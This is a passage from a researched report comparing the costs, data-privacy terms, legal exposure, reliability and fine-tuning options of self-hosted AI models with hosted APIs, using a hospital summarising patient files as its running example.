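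Correcting the ratio can lengthen or shorten the payback period, depending on which other figures are held constant. The table shows the recalculated payback periods for Kimi K2 against GPT-5, with electricity at $169 in every case.

| Assumption | Million input tokens | Million output tokens | Hosted bill | Payback in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One input to two output, as published | 169.0 | 337.9 | $3,591 | 70 |
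| Two input to one output, same total | 337.9 | 169.0 | $2,112 | 124 |
| Two input to one output, same output | 675.9 | 337.9 | $4,224 | 59 |
| Two input to one output, all 506.9 million are output | 1,013.8 | 506.9 | $6,336 | 39 |

If the total number of tokens stays the same, the machine replaces fewer of the expensive output tokens, so the saving shrinks. This wrongly assumes that an input token takes as much machine time as an output token, although prefill is much faster than decode. Keeping the number of output tokens the same wrongly assumes that the machine can read four times as much text as in the published version without taking longer. The last row is there because Pan and colleagues call their monthly volume "token generation capacity", which suggests that they mean output alone.

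How much hosted use a machine can replace depends on how much long inputs slow it down. In tests by Knoop and Holtmann, an RTX 5090 running an 8-billion-parameter model produced 411 output tokens per second with inputs of 8,000 tokens and 232 with inputs of 16,000. Output fell by 44%, but each output token came with twice as much input. At GPT-5's prices, the card replaced about 1.2 cents of hosted use per second in both cases. A buyer can therefore estimate this value without assuming a ratio of input to output tokens, by running typical documents through the machine, counting both kinds of tokens and pricing them at the hosted rates.

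The mix of input and output tokens also affects Patil's comparison with hosted models. He found that Mixtral 8x7B on two H100s cost $15.25 per million output tokens at one request per second, slightly more than the $15 Anthropic charged for Sonnet 4.6 output. He concluded that self-hosting Mixtral costs more below about 1.5 to 2 requests per second. But for every million tokens it generates, the server also processes two million input tokens, and Anthropic would charge for those too. At about $3 per million input tokens, the hosted bill would be $21, so Mixtral would still be cheaper at one request per second. He is right, though, that prompt caching and batch discounts, which he left out, would lower the hosted bill.

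### Staff, servers and working memory

Pan and colleagues leave staff and maintenance to future work. Half of an engineer's time, at $75,000 a year, costs $6,250 a month. That is more than the $3,591 monthly GPT-5 bill that Kimi K2's GPUs replace, so on the published assumptions the purchase never pays back. Running the GPUs around the clock would save $7,941 a month after wages, enough to recover the purchase price in 30 months. A specialist would cost more. *Hosted AI APIs vs Self-Hosted Models* (Laurent, 2026) cites $275,000 a year, with benefits, for one in GPU infrastructure. Paying for half of that specialist's time would extend the payback period to about 88 months, even with around-the-clock use.

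The hardware prices cover only the GPUs. Sixteen A100s also need at least two servers with processors, ordinary memory, drives, power supplies and fast links between the GPUs. For the newer H100, Laurent puts the price at about $31,000 for a single card and $250,000 to $320,000 for a complete eight-GPU server, so the other parts can add up to 29% to the price of the cards. The same markup would lengthen Kimi K2's payback period from 70 months to 90.

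Memory is also a problem. EXAONE 4.0 has 32 billion parameters, which at 8 bits fill all 32 GB of an RTX 5090 and leave no room for the KV cache. Reaching the listed 200 tokens per second would take at least four simultaneous users, each with their own cache, because the card's memory bandwidth limits a single user to 56 tokens per second. A 4-bit version would fit. Llama 3.3 70B leaves about 10 GB free on its single A100, enough for three patient files. Serving more people than that would require a second A100, which would lengthen the longest payback period from 17.8 months to about 36.

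*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) includes more of these costs, estimating $1.013 million over five years for an owned system of eight B300 GPUs, including power, cooling and maintenance. That is about $17,000 a month before wages. According to the paper, hosted models may still be better when use is low or comes in bursts.

### Falling prices

A payback of 70 months also depends on GPT-5's price staying where it was in 2025 for almost six years. If the saving starts at *m* dollars a month and shrinks at a constant rate *g* per month, then after *t* months the total saved is

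(*m* ÷ *g*) × (1 − e^(−*gt*))

The part in the second pair of brackets approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the total can never exceed *m* ÷ *g*, however long the machine lasts. If prices halve every year, *g* is ln 2 ÷ 12, or 0.0578. At that rate, $3,591 a month adds up to at most about $62,000, even before subtracting the cost of electricity. That is roughly a quarter of what the GPUs cost.

The simple payback time is the purchase price divided by the first month's saving. The hardware can pay for itself only if that time is shorter than 1 ÷ *g*. If prices halve every year, the limit is 17.3 months, and a machine with a simple payback time of 12 months would take about 20 months to pay for itself.

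| Fall in hosted prices | Most that $3,591 a month can add up to | Longest simple payback that can succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To a tenth every year | $19,000 | 5.2 months |
| To a fifth every year | $27,000 | 7.5 months |
| By half every 12 months | $62,000 | 17.3 months |
| By half every 1.10 years | $68,000 | 19.0 months |
| By half every 1.55 years | $96,000 | 26.8 months |

If hosted prices halve every year, savings alone would not cover the purchase of hardware for Kimi K2, even with around-the-clock use. The savings would peak at about $209,000 after four and a half years, when electricity would start to cost more than the hosted service. If the hardware were resold after four years for 20% of its purchase price, as assumed in the hardware section, the buyer would come out about $16,000 ahead, before paying any staff.

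The two fastest rates in the table come from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which tracked the cost of reaching a given score on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. That cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for the models that offered the best scores for the money. The paper measured the cost of whole test runs rather than the price per token.

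The two slowest rates come from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026). Du found that listed prices halved every 1.10 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, with no clear trend for flagships. These estimates are shaky because time explains only 19% to 31% of the variation in prices, and Du counts GPT-4 as a flagship in one place and as the start of the mid-priced trend in another.

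*Cheaper, not catching up* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated analysis of 358 models listed on OpenRouter, found no measurable trend in the price of new models since May 2023, whether open or closed. This is compatible with the sharp falls that Gundlach and colleagues found in the price for a given level of ability, because vendors keep charging similar prices for better models. The savings from a machine that runs the same model for years depend on what the market later charges for that model's level of ability, so the faster rates of decline apply. A hospital that would otherwise always pay for the newest hosted model could save about as much in its fourth year as in its first, but by then its own model would be far behind the newest hosted one.

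A GPU owner can also benefit from better models and software. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a threefold yearly fall in prices to these improvements, after allowing for cheaper hardware, and the owner can install many of them for free. The machine then does more or better work for the same electricity. This slows the decline in the saving from owning hardware, though each upgrade takes staff time.

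Hosted prices could also rise. Analysys Mason's *AI bill shock* describes the companies that sell tokens as loss-making, and they can't lose money forever. According to the article, ownership appeals to some companies because it replaces an unpredictable fee with a known cost. Such a company may reasonably pay somewhat more on average to avoid a bill that grows tenfold in six months, as Tinder's did, although a spending cap could give it much of the same protection.

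### The same calculation at late-2026 prices

Moonshot's newer Kimi K2.6 is the same size as K2, so it can run on the same 16 A100s. Decart's *Model catalog* lists it at 66 cents per million input tokens and $3.41 per million output tokens. Another host charged similar prices for the related Kimi K2.7 Code in July, at 74 cents and $3.50, according to Morph's *DeepInfra Pricing* (2026).

The table keeps the published GPU price, speed and mix of tokens, and changes only what the hosted alternative costs.

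| Hosted alternative | Price per million, input / output | Monthly bill, working hours | Payback, working hours | Payback, around the clock | Around the clock, with half an engineer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $14,869 | 16 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $3,717 | 68 months | 16 months | 28 months |
| Kimi K2.6 at a third-party host | $0.66 / $3.41 | $1,264 | 219 months | 53 months | Never |

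The GPUs look like an excellent purchase compared with Astra but a terrible one compared with the third-party host. The host is the stricter comparison, and the fairer one because it offers the same model. Most of the saving over a proprietary model comes from switching to a cheaper model, which the customer can do without buying hardware. In the GPT-6.2 Sol row, for example, moving from Sol to Kimi K2.6 at Decart cuts the monthly bill by $2,453, and buying $240,000 worth of GPUs saves another $1,095 a month. A buyer who compares ownership only with Sol attributes all $3,548 to the hardware, although 69% of it comes from the change of model.

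The comparison with Astra is also flawed because it depends on K2.6 being able to do Astra's work. If K2.6 can't, the customer still has to pay for Astra. If it can, the customer has been overpaying and should leave Astra whether or not it buys GPUs.

The gap is wider still for smaller models. DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing* lists gpt-oss-120b at 10 cents per million input tokens and 70 cents per million output tokens. The two A100s that Pan and colleagues chose for this model produce 139.4 million tokens a month, which would cost $70 at DigitalOcean. After $21 for electricity, the saving is $49 a month, which would take 51 years to recover the $30,000 spent on hardware, compared with the published range of 3.9 to 30.9 months.

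Prices vary between hosts, here mostly for input. Cloudflare's *gpt-oss-120b* lists 35 cents for input and 75 cents for output for the same model. A patient summary costs 0.32 cents there and 0.12 cents at DigitalOcean, a larger difference than the output prices suggest. At the lower price, the break-even point for the hospital's PC rises from 47,800 files a month to about 870,000, more than twice as many as its graphics card could summarise in working hours. The host would also provide a larger model than the card can hold.

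Buying hardware is more likely to pay for itself when it replaces a hosted service for one of the largest models, because hosts charge much more for those. OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* listed 19 companies that offered Kimi K3 in November. Their output prices ranged from $9.50 to $22.50 per million tokens, and the most common offer was $3 for input and $15 for output. Customers paid much less than $3 for input on average. At the busiest host, caching covered 96% of the input and lowered the average input price to 41 cents. Some hosts also sell slower service at a discount. One charges $2.15 for input and $11.25 for output on Kimi K3 when the customer doesn't need an immediate answer.

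An open-weight model hosted by a third party isn't always cheaper than a proprietary one. K3, for example, usually costs 50% more than GPT-6.2 Sol. The Stochastic Parrot found that closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much as open ones, but its sample included many small open models. Among leading models only, Tunguz put the price of the median open-weight model just 15% below that of GPT-5.2 in July.

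On current hardware, the 20-step agent run (580,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens) would cost 52 cents. In imec's test, eight B300s running K3 produced 122 tokens per second in total, so one run would use 82 seconds of full-load time, at the system cost of $0.00633 per second given in *The Reasoning Tax*.

| Way of doing the run | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| K3 on an owned server, 20% utilisation | $2.60 |
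| GPT-6.2 Astra, with caching | $1.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, with caching | $0.99 |
| K3 on an owned server, never idle | $0.52 |
| K3 at a third-party host, $3 / $15 with caching | $0.45 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, with caching | $0.27 |

The owned server is cheaper than Fable 5.2 above about 52% utilisation, assuming that K3 needs no more tokens than Fable for the same job and that staff cost nothing. It costs more than the third-party host even at 100% utilisation. However, better configuration can sometimes double the server's throughput, which would make it cheaper than the host above 57% utilisation.

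A large host's costs are probably far lower than either figure for K3 suggests. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* estimates that a large cloud company that owns its chips can serve K3 to agents for 8 cents per million tokens on B200s and 11 cents on B300s, counting input and output together. At those rates, the 20-step run would cost 5 to 7 cents. Hourly chip costs explain little of the difference, since a B300 costs such a company $2.26 an hour and the system in *The Reasoning Tax* costs about $2.85 an hour per GPU. The cloud company gets much more text out of each chip because it runs fuller batches and better-tuned software.

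These estimates leave out staff and idle time, so they don't show a host's actual profit, but they suggest that hosts could cut K3's price a lot if competition pushed them to. Gundlach and colleagues expect competition to lower the prices of open-weight models in general, since any company with GPUs can offer the same model and undercut the others. A buyer of eight B300s would then have to recover five years of costs against a falling hosted price, while a host's customers could pay the lower price.

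## Control over data and continuity of service

Organisations also buy GPUs to keep sensitive data on site, or to stop depending on a vendor that can go offline or change its terms. Whether they succeed depends on what vendors do with prompts and how well the organisation can take over the vendor's other work.

### A patient's name in a hosted service

When a nurse asks a hosted model to summarise a file that begins with a patient's name, the hospital's software encrypts the request and sends it over the internet. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* specifies TLS 1.2 or higher, the same kind of encryption that protects online banking. The vendor then decrypts the request, because the model can't work on encrypted text. While the model writes the summary, the vendor's machines hold the name in readable form in memory, along with a processed copy of the file in the KV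 cache.

Automated classifiers check the exchange for signs of misuse, such as an attempt to write malware. The vendor may also log the prompt and the reply to look for patterns later, and it deletes the log after a set period. The table gives the standard terms for business customers in late 2026. Its sources are OpenAI; Anthropic's *API and data retention* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*; and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* and *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

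| | OpenAI's API | Anthropic's API | Gemini on Google Cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on customers' data | Only if the customer opts in | Only with the customer's permission | Only with the customer's permission |
| Ordinary prompts | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | Up to 24 hours in a cache |
| Prompts flagged as possible misuse | Longer than 30 days if the law or safety requires it | Up to 2 years | Up to 90 days |

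Anthropic promises in its developer documentation not to keep conversations by default, except those with its most capable models, but on its privacy pages it promises to delete them within 30 days. A hospital should plan for its data to be kept for up to 30 days unless its contract sets a shorter limit.

OpenAI keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them, unless the customer sets an expiry date, so a hospital that uploads patient files without one has to remember to delete them. Google's 90-day log applies only to customers who accepted the standard online terms. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default.

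### What zero retention covers

Under a zero-retention agreement, the vendor answers the request and then keeps neither the prompt nor the reply. OpenAI and Anthropic both decide case by case which customers get one. The agreement covers ordinary requests, but not every feature:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch jobs | Stored until deleted | Stored for 29 days |
| Uploaded files | Stored until deleted | Stored until deleted or expired |
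| Code that the model runs on the vendor's machines | Temporary files until the session expires | Up to 30 days |
| Flagged content | Images that may show child abuse | Up to 2 years |

Zero retention doesn't cover batch processing, so the hospital would have to give up zero retention for its archived patient files to get the half-price batch rate on them. Anthropic's separate arrangement for US health data blocks batches altogether, so the hospital pays full price under that arrangement. Prompt caching works under both arrangements because Anthropic holds the cache in memory and deletes it soon after it expires.

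Even under a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which describe the exchange without reproducing it. The agreement also does not cover Anthropic's chat interfaces for teams and companies. If a hospital has zero retention for its record system, a doctor who pastes a file from that system into one of these interfaces could still leave a stored copy.

The vendors' strongest models have become a special case. Anthropic defends its 30-day rule for Fable and Mythos by arguing that an attacker can spread a cyberattack over many requests that each look harmless, so a system that checks them one at a time will miss it. OpenAI accepts this argument but chose a different solution, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August. Its Private Safety Processing automatically compares related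 requests, while the customer stores the content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company receives only a short signal about the type of risk.

Anthropic's later system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, works similarly, but Anthropic sends the warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Under both designs, the vendor's software still reads the prompts, so the customer has to trust that software even if no vendor employee ever looks at a patient's file.

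### Where the processing happens

A customer can often choose the region where the vendor stores its data, but the vendor may process that data elsewhere. OpenAI offers both regional storage and regional processing in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. In the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, India, Singapore and South Korea, it offers only regional storage, so a London hospital that chooses the British region may still have its files processed abroad.

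Anthropic may route requests to the United States, Europe, Asia or Australia by default, according to its *Where are your servers located?* On Anthropic's own API, customers can restrict processing to the United States but to no other region, and *Data residency* lists the United States as the only storage location. A European hospital that wants Claude to process its files in Europe therefore has to buy access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* presents these platforms as the way to meet local requirements. Customers of these companies must also select a regional endpoint, because a global endpoint sends each request to any region with available capacity.

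Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data that a US vendor controls, wherever the vendor stores it, including in a European data centre.

### The preservation order against OpenAI

A court can also override a vendor's promise to delete data. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan) notes that the order covered even conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete. OpenAI asked the judge to reconsider, and she refused within days.

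The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to ordinary API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. API customers with zero retention were also exempt because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve.

In October, the court approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to hold most of the logs it had already set aside, but not those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving data from certain accounts, which the parties listed in an appendix, according to Maatman and colleagues. If an Ohio clinic had sent a patient's file through the ordinary API on 1 June, it would have expected OpenAI to delete the file by 1 July, but OpenAI could still have had it in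 late October.

The court ordered OpenAI to hand over logs as well as keep them. On 5 January 2026, a district judge upheld an order for the company to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI had offered to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. The judge held that the law didn't require the least intrusive method. *News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a July motion in which the publishers accused the company of hiding and destroying records.

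A judge can also order a hospital to preserve the logs on its own server, but the hospital would receive the order directly and could argue against it. The clinic in Ohio had no part in the lawsuit that affected its data.

### The same prompt on a local server

On a local server, the nurse's request stays on the hospital's network, and no vendor receives it. The hospital must decide who may use the model and how long to keep the logs, and must also install security updates and detect break-ins. Copies of the patient's name can end up in unexpected places, such as a nightly backup or the log of a web server that passes requests to the model.

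Common programs for serving models need careful setup before they are safe to share. By default, Ollama, a popular program for running models on a PC, accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to other machines, and possibly to the whole internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 publicly reachable Ollama servers over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once, so the number reachable at any given moment was much lower, but about 23,000 kept appearing and accounted for most of the activity.

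Nearly half of the servers in the study supported tool calling, which lets a model run code or query other systems. If a hospital connected such a server to patient records and left it exposed, a stranger might obtain the records by asking the model for them.

vLLM can require a password-like API key, but it checks the key only on some of its web addresses. vLLM's *Security* lists others that stay open, including one that runs the model and others that pause it or change its weights. If the model runs on several servers, they also exchange data without encryption. The developers recommend putting those servers on an isolated network and placing a reverse proxy in front, a separate program that checks each user and passes on only permitted requests.

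The programs that serve models also have bugs. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) describes a serious flaw, reported in June, that let attackers get past vLLM's login check. A vendor fixes a flaw like this once for all its customers, but a hospital running its own model needs someone to hear about the flaw, test the update and install it quickly.

A large hospital that runs its own record servers already has staff who maintain servers every week. A small practice without an IT department would probably protect its patients' data better with a reputable vendor and a good contract.

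### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is a middle option that lets customers use someone else's machine without its owner being able to read their data. Ordinary encryption protects data in transit and on disk, but a program has to decrypt the data to work on it. With confidential computing, the chip runs the program in an area of memory that the rest of the machine can't read. Recent server processors from Intel and AMD support this, as do Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the H100 onwards.

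The customer's software asks for proof before it sends anything:

1. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded in the sealed area.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one.
4. If both are right, it sends the patient's file, encrypted so that only the sealed area can open it.

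This proof, called remote attestation, identifies the program but can't show that the program keeps prompts private. If the program writes prompts to a log outside the sealed area, the owner can read them. The method best suits open-weight models on rented GPUs, because the customer can choose and inspect the software.

The customer also has to trust the chip maker and anyone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could read traffic between the processor and its memory. The attack extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and could then forge the proof that Nvidia's GPUs rely on. It requires physical access, which is harder to get in a large cloud company's data centre than at a small host. Confidential computing doesn't protect continuity of service, because the owner can still switch the machine off.

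The customer-held keys in OpenAI's and Anthropic's new safety systems protect stored prompts, but the model still processes the text in ordinary memory.

### HIPAA and the GDPR

HIPAA (the US health privacy law) and the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) both allow an outside company to process patient data under a suitable contract, so neither forces a hospital to run models on its own hardware.

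| | HIPAA | GDPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hospital | Covered entity | Controller, which decides why and how to use the data |
| The vendor | Business associate | Processor, which acts on the controller's instructions |
| Contract between them | Business associate agreement | Data processing agreement |
| Processing abroad | No general ban | Allowed with safeguards, such as standard contract clauses |
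| Deadline after a breach | 60 days to tell patients | 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless a risk to people is unlikely |

The vendor's role depends on how the hospital buys the model. Anthropic is the data processor for Claude on its own API and in Microsoft's Foundry, but Amazon is the processor on Bedrock, so a hospital using Bedrock needs a contract with Amazon.

A business associate agreement covers only certain features. OpenAI's doesn't cover live web search, because the search sends text to outside services. Anthropic's excludes the tool that fetches web pages, even though that tool can qualify for zero retention, and it also excludes Claude Code on the API. Anthropic's API blocks most, but not all, of the features that its health-data arrangement excludes, so staff have to check the list before they send patient data.

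HIPAA doesn't require zero retention. Anthropic lets customers with a business associate agreement use Fable through its HIPAA-ready API, which stores data for the usual 30 days. The arrangement relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs to protect the data during that time.

With a local model, the hospital avoids the contract with a model vendor but keeps its other legal duties. It still has to assess the risks, limit access and report breaches. An outside technician who can see patient files while repairing the server may need a similar contract. Stricter rules can apply in some places, such as France, which requires companies that host health data for others to hold a special certificate. A law firm's client can also forbid the firm from using outside services altogether, in which case a local model may be the only option.

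### Outages

A hospital that relies on a hosted model loses it whenever the vendor, the cloud company or its own internet connection fails. Uptime percentages make these interruptions look small:

| Uptime | Time offline in a 730-hour month |
| --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 44 minutes |
| 99.5% | 3.7 hours |
| 99% | 7.3 hours |
| 98% | 14.6 hours |

A single outage can use up several months' allowance for downtime. On 10 June 2025, a routine software update disconnected many of OpenAI's GPU servers from the network, and ChatGPT and the API had problems for more than ten hours. Ten hours fully offline would reduce a month's uptime to 98.6%. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's largest cloud region disrupted thousands of companies' services for about 15 hours.

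A second vendor can serve as a backup, but both services may fail together if they share a supplier. If two services are each available 99.5% of the time and fail independently, both are down at the same time for 0.5% × 0.5% of the month, or about one minute. On 18 November 2025, however, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many companies, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users for about three hours.

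The backup also has to be ready before the outage, with a signed agreement that covers patient data, prompts that staff have tested on the other model, and a rate limit high enough for the hospital's full traffic. Vendors often give new accounts low limits and raise them as customers spend more, so a vendor may reject most requests from an unused backup account on the day the hospital needs it. Switching regions doesn't add capacity at Anthropic, where all regions share one limit.

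### Changed terms and lost access

A vendor can keep its service running and still make it unusable for a particular customer. From June 2026, Anthropic's 30-day rule forced organisations that had zero retention to accept storage or stay on older models. Anthropic says these were the only business customers affected. In early September, after many customers had objected, it offered eligible ones a temporary exemption. By then, a hospital with strict rules on storage could have been unable to use the company's best generally available model for nearly three months. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change, since Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gives 30 days as the default and allows the company to withdraw the exemption.

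OpenAI has likewise reserved the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer, provided it gives written notice. Vendors also retire individual model versions and sometimes whole services. OpenAI, for example, shut down its video API on 24 September 2026.

Companies can also lose access for commercial or political reasons. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding software company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by organisations in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the companies operate, so a European subsidiary of a Chinese group could lose the service.

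Providers can also close an account over suspected misuse. Google Cloud may contact a customer about flagged prompts, and if the problem continues, it can suspend access to its models or to Google Cloud services more broadly. A hospital that also keeps its records with Google could then lose access to those records as well as to the model's summaries, so it should find out beforehand whom to call and how to appeal.

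Governments can block a service as well. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data through its chatbot. DeepSeek's published weights remained available, and anyone who had downloaded them could keep running the model. An organisation that uses an open-weight model through a third-party host is partly protected in the same way, because it can move to another host or rent GPUs.

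### Keeping a local model running

A local server keeps working when a vendor closes an account or the internet connection fails, but not when its power supply burns out. If a hospital has one server and waits three days for a spare part once a year, its uptime is 99.2%, even if nothing else goes wrong. For a small setup, a spare PC would reduce the wait to the time it takes someone to switch over.

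Casually run machines have much worse uptime. SentinelLABS singled out 5,000 of the exposed Ollama servers for their high capability and availability, and these averaged 87% uptime, or about 95 hours offline a month. That average gives a rough idea of what to expect from a PC under somebody's desk. It is of little use for predicting the uptime of a well-run hospital server, because some owners of the exposed machines probably switch them off at night.

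Replacing the person who runs the server can be harder than replacing a part. In a small installation, one engineer often does all the work, and nobody else knows how the system fits together. A successor would need the months of learning that Pan allows for. During that time the model may keep running, but security updates will pile up and the next fault could take days to repair. Written instructions help, as does having a second employee restart the system from scratch twice a year using only those instructions.

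## Fine-tuning on protected data

A hospital that wants every summary in its house style can describe the style in the prompt or fine-tune a model on summaries its doctors have written. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and details from patient files can end up in them. Describing the style in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged and is often enough.

### When a prompt is enough

If the model lacks facts, retrieval is usually a better choice than fine-tuning. Retrieval software searches the hospital's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Staff can correct a document and the model will use the new version at once. They can also delete one patient's file, or restrict it to the doctors who treat that patient. Fine-tuning doesn't allow this control, because the hospital can't reliably remove a file's contents from the weights without retraining, and anyone who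 can use the model can try to extract them.

Fine-tuning suits tasks where the model has the facts but responds in the wrong way. Supervised tuning trains a model on inputs paired with the desired outputs. Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform training overview* recommends it when the output is easy to define and not too complex. Sorting radiology reports into four categories fits that description.

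Even then, it makes sense to try a better prompt first. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) tested fifteen open-weight models on medical reports and found that they came close to expert annotators without any fine-tuning. A careful description of the task mattered more than model size. In *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (2025), small open-weight models gave replies that the software couldn't parse 10% to 20% of the time. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced that to between 1% and 4%.

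Including examples in a prompt makes it longer, but caching keeps the cost down. Three sample files with their summaries add 25,500 tokens. On Sonnet 5.5, these tokens cost 5.1 cents per request at the full input price and about 0.26 cents when read from the cache. Shortening prompts is therefore a weak reason on its own to fine-tune a hosted model.

### How much memory training needs

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. With Adam, the usual optimiser (the procedure that calculates each adjustment), every parameter takes up 16 bytes:

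| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
| --- | --- |
| The weight, at 16 bits | 2 |
| The gradient, which gives the direction of the next adjustment | 2 |
| A more exact 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 |
| Two running averages based on past gradients | 8 |

A model with 32 billion parameters needs 512 GB for this, eight times as much as its weights take up at 16 bits.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of that. A model's weights are arranged in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. *LoRA* (2021) proposed freezing each original matrix *W*₀ and training only a correction to it:

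*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

If *W*₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* is a *d* × *r* matrix and *A* is an *r* × *k* matrix, where the rank *r* is a small number that the user chooses. Multiplying *B* by *A* gives a full-size *d* × *k* correction, but training adjusts only the *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers in *B* and *A*. With *d* = *k* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, a 128-fold reduction.

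*B* usually starts as all zeros, so the correction has no effect until training begins. After training, the owner can permanently add *BA* to the original matrix. *BaLoRA* (2026) notes that the merged model takes no more computation to run than the original.

In Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, for example, rank-16 adapters on all the large matrices in its 64 layers contain about 134 million parameters, equal to 0.4% of the model's own count. At 16 bytes per parameter, the adapters need 2.1 GB of memory.

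| Method, for 32 billion parameters | Original weights | Everything else | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 64 GB | 448 GB | 512 GB |
| LoRA on 16-bit weights | 64 GB | 2.1 GB | 66 GB |
| LoRA on 4-bit weights | 16 GB | 2.1 GB | 18 GB |

These totals leave out the intermediate results that the GPU keeps while it processes each training text, which grow with the length of the text. A real training run can need much more memory. Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, trained a 12-billion-parameter model whose 4-bit weights should fill 6 GB. Their software had reserved about 12 GB before training started, and they estimated a peak of up to 20 GB with texts of at most 2,048 tokens.

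A 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would therefore be a tight fit on a 32 GB RTX 5090, especially with patient files of 8,000 tokens. A 48 GB card is safer. LoRA on 16-bit weights needs at least an 80 GB H100, and full fine-tuning needs about eight of them. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes LoRA as cheaper and as needing less training data, while full fine-tuning can reach higher quality.

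### Hosted fine-tuning in late 2026

Hosted fine-tuning takes less skill, but the choice of models has become small:

| Service | What customers can fine-tune | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Older models such as GPT-4.1 | Closed to new customers; no new training after 6 January 2027 |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generally available since 20 November 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's Nova models and Meta's Llama 3.1 to 3.3 | Available; Claude 3 Haiku retired |

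OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. In May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model for 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, and their models will run until OpenAI retires the base model. It retires GPT-4.1 on 14 January, so a GPT-4.1 model trained on the last day would run for about a week. Customers already had few base models to choose from. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a user complained that only GPT-4.1 variants were open to supervised training.

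Google, by contrast, has added tuning, at least for its smaller models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash in November, with training in the United States or the European Union. Tuning doesn't appear in that month's entries for the new Gemini 4 models. A European hospital should also run the tuned model on the European endpoint rather than the global one.

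According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a file of examples, ideally at least 100 to 500, and picks a model and an adapter size. The customer can also protect the tuned model with its own encryption key. Google then serves it from an endpoint in the customer's account. In December 2025, Google Cloud excluded supervised fine-tuning from its service-level agreements, so a hospital should check which guarantees apply.

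Anthropic's models can no longer be fine-tuned on Amazon Bedrock. When the fine-tuning service opened, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Bedrock the only fully managed way to fine-tune Claude. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, and only in Amazon's Oregon region. AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* gives 10 September as the date the model stopped working there.

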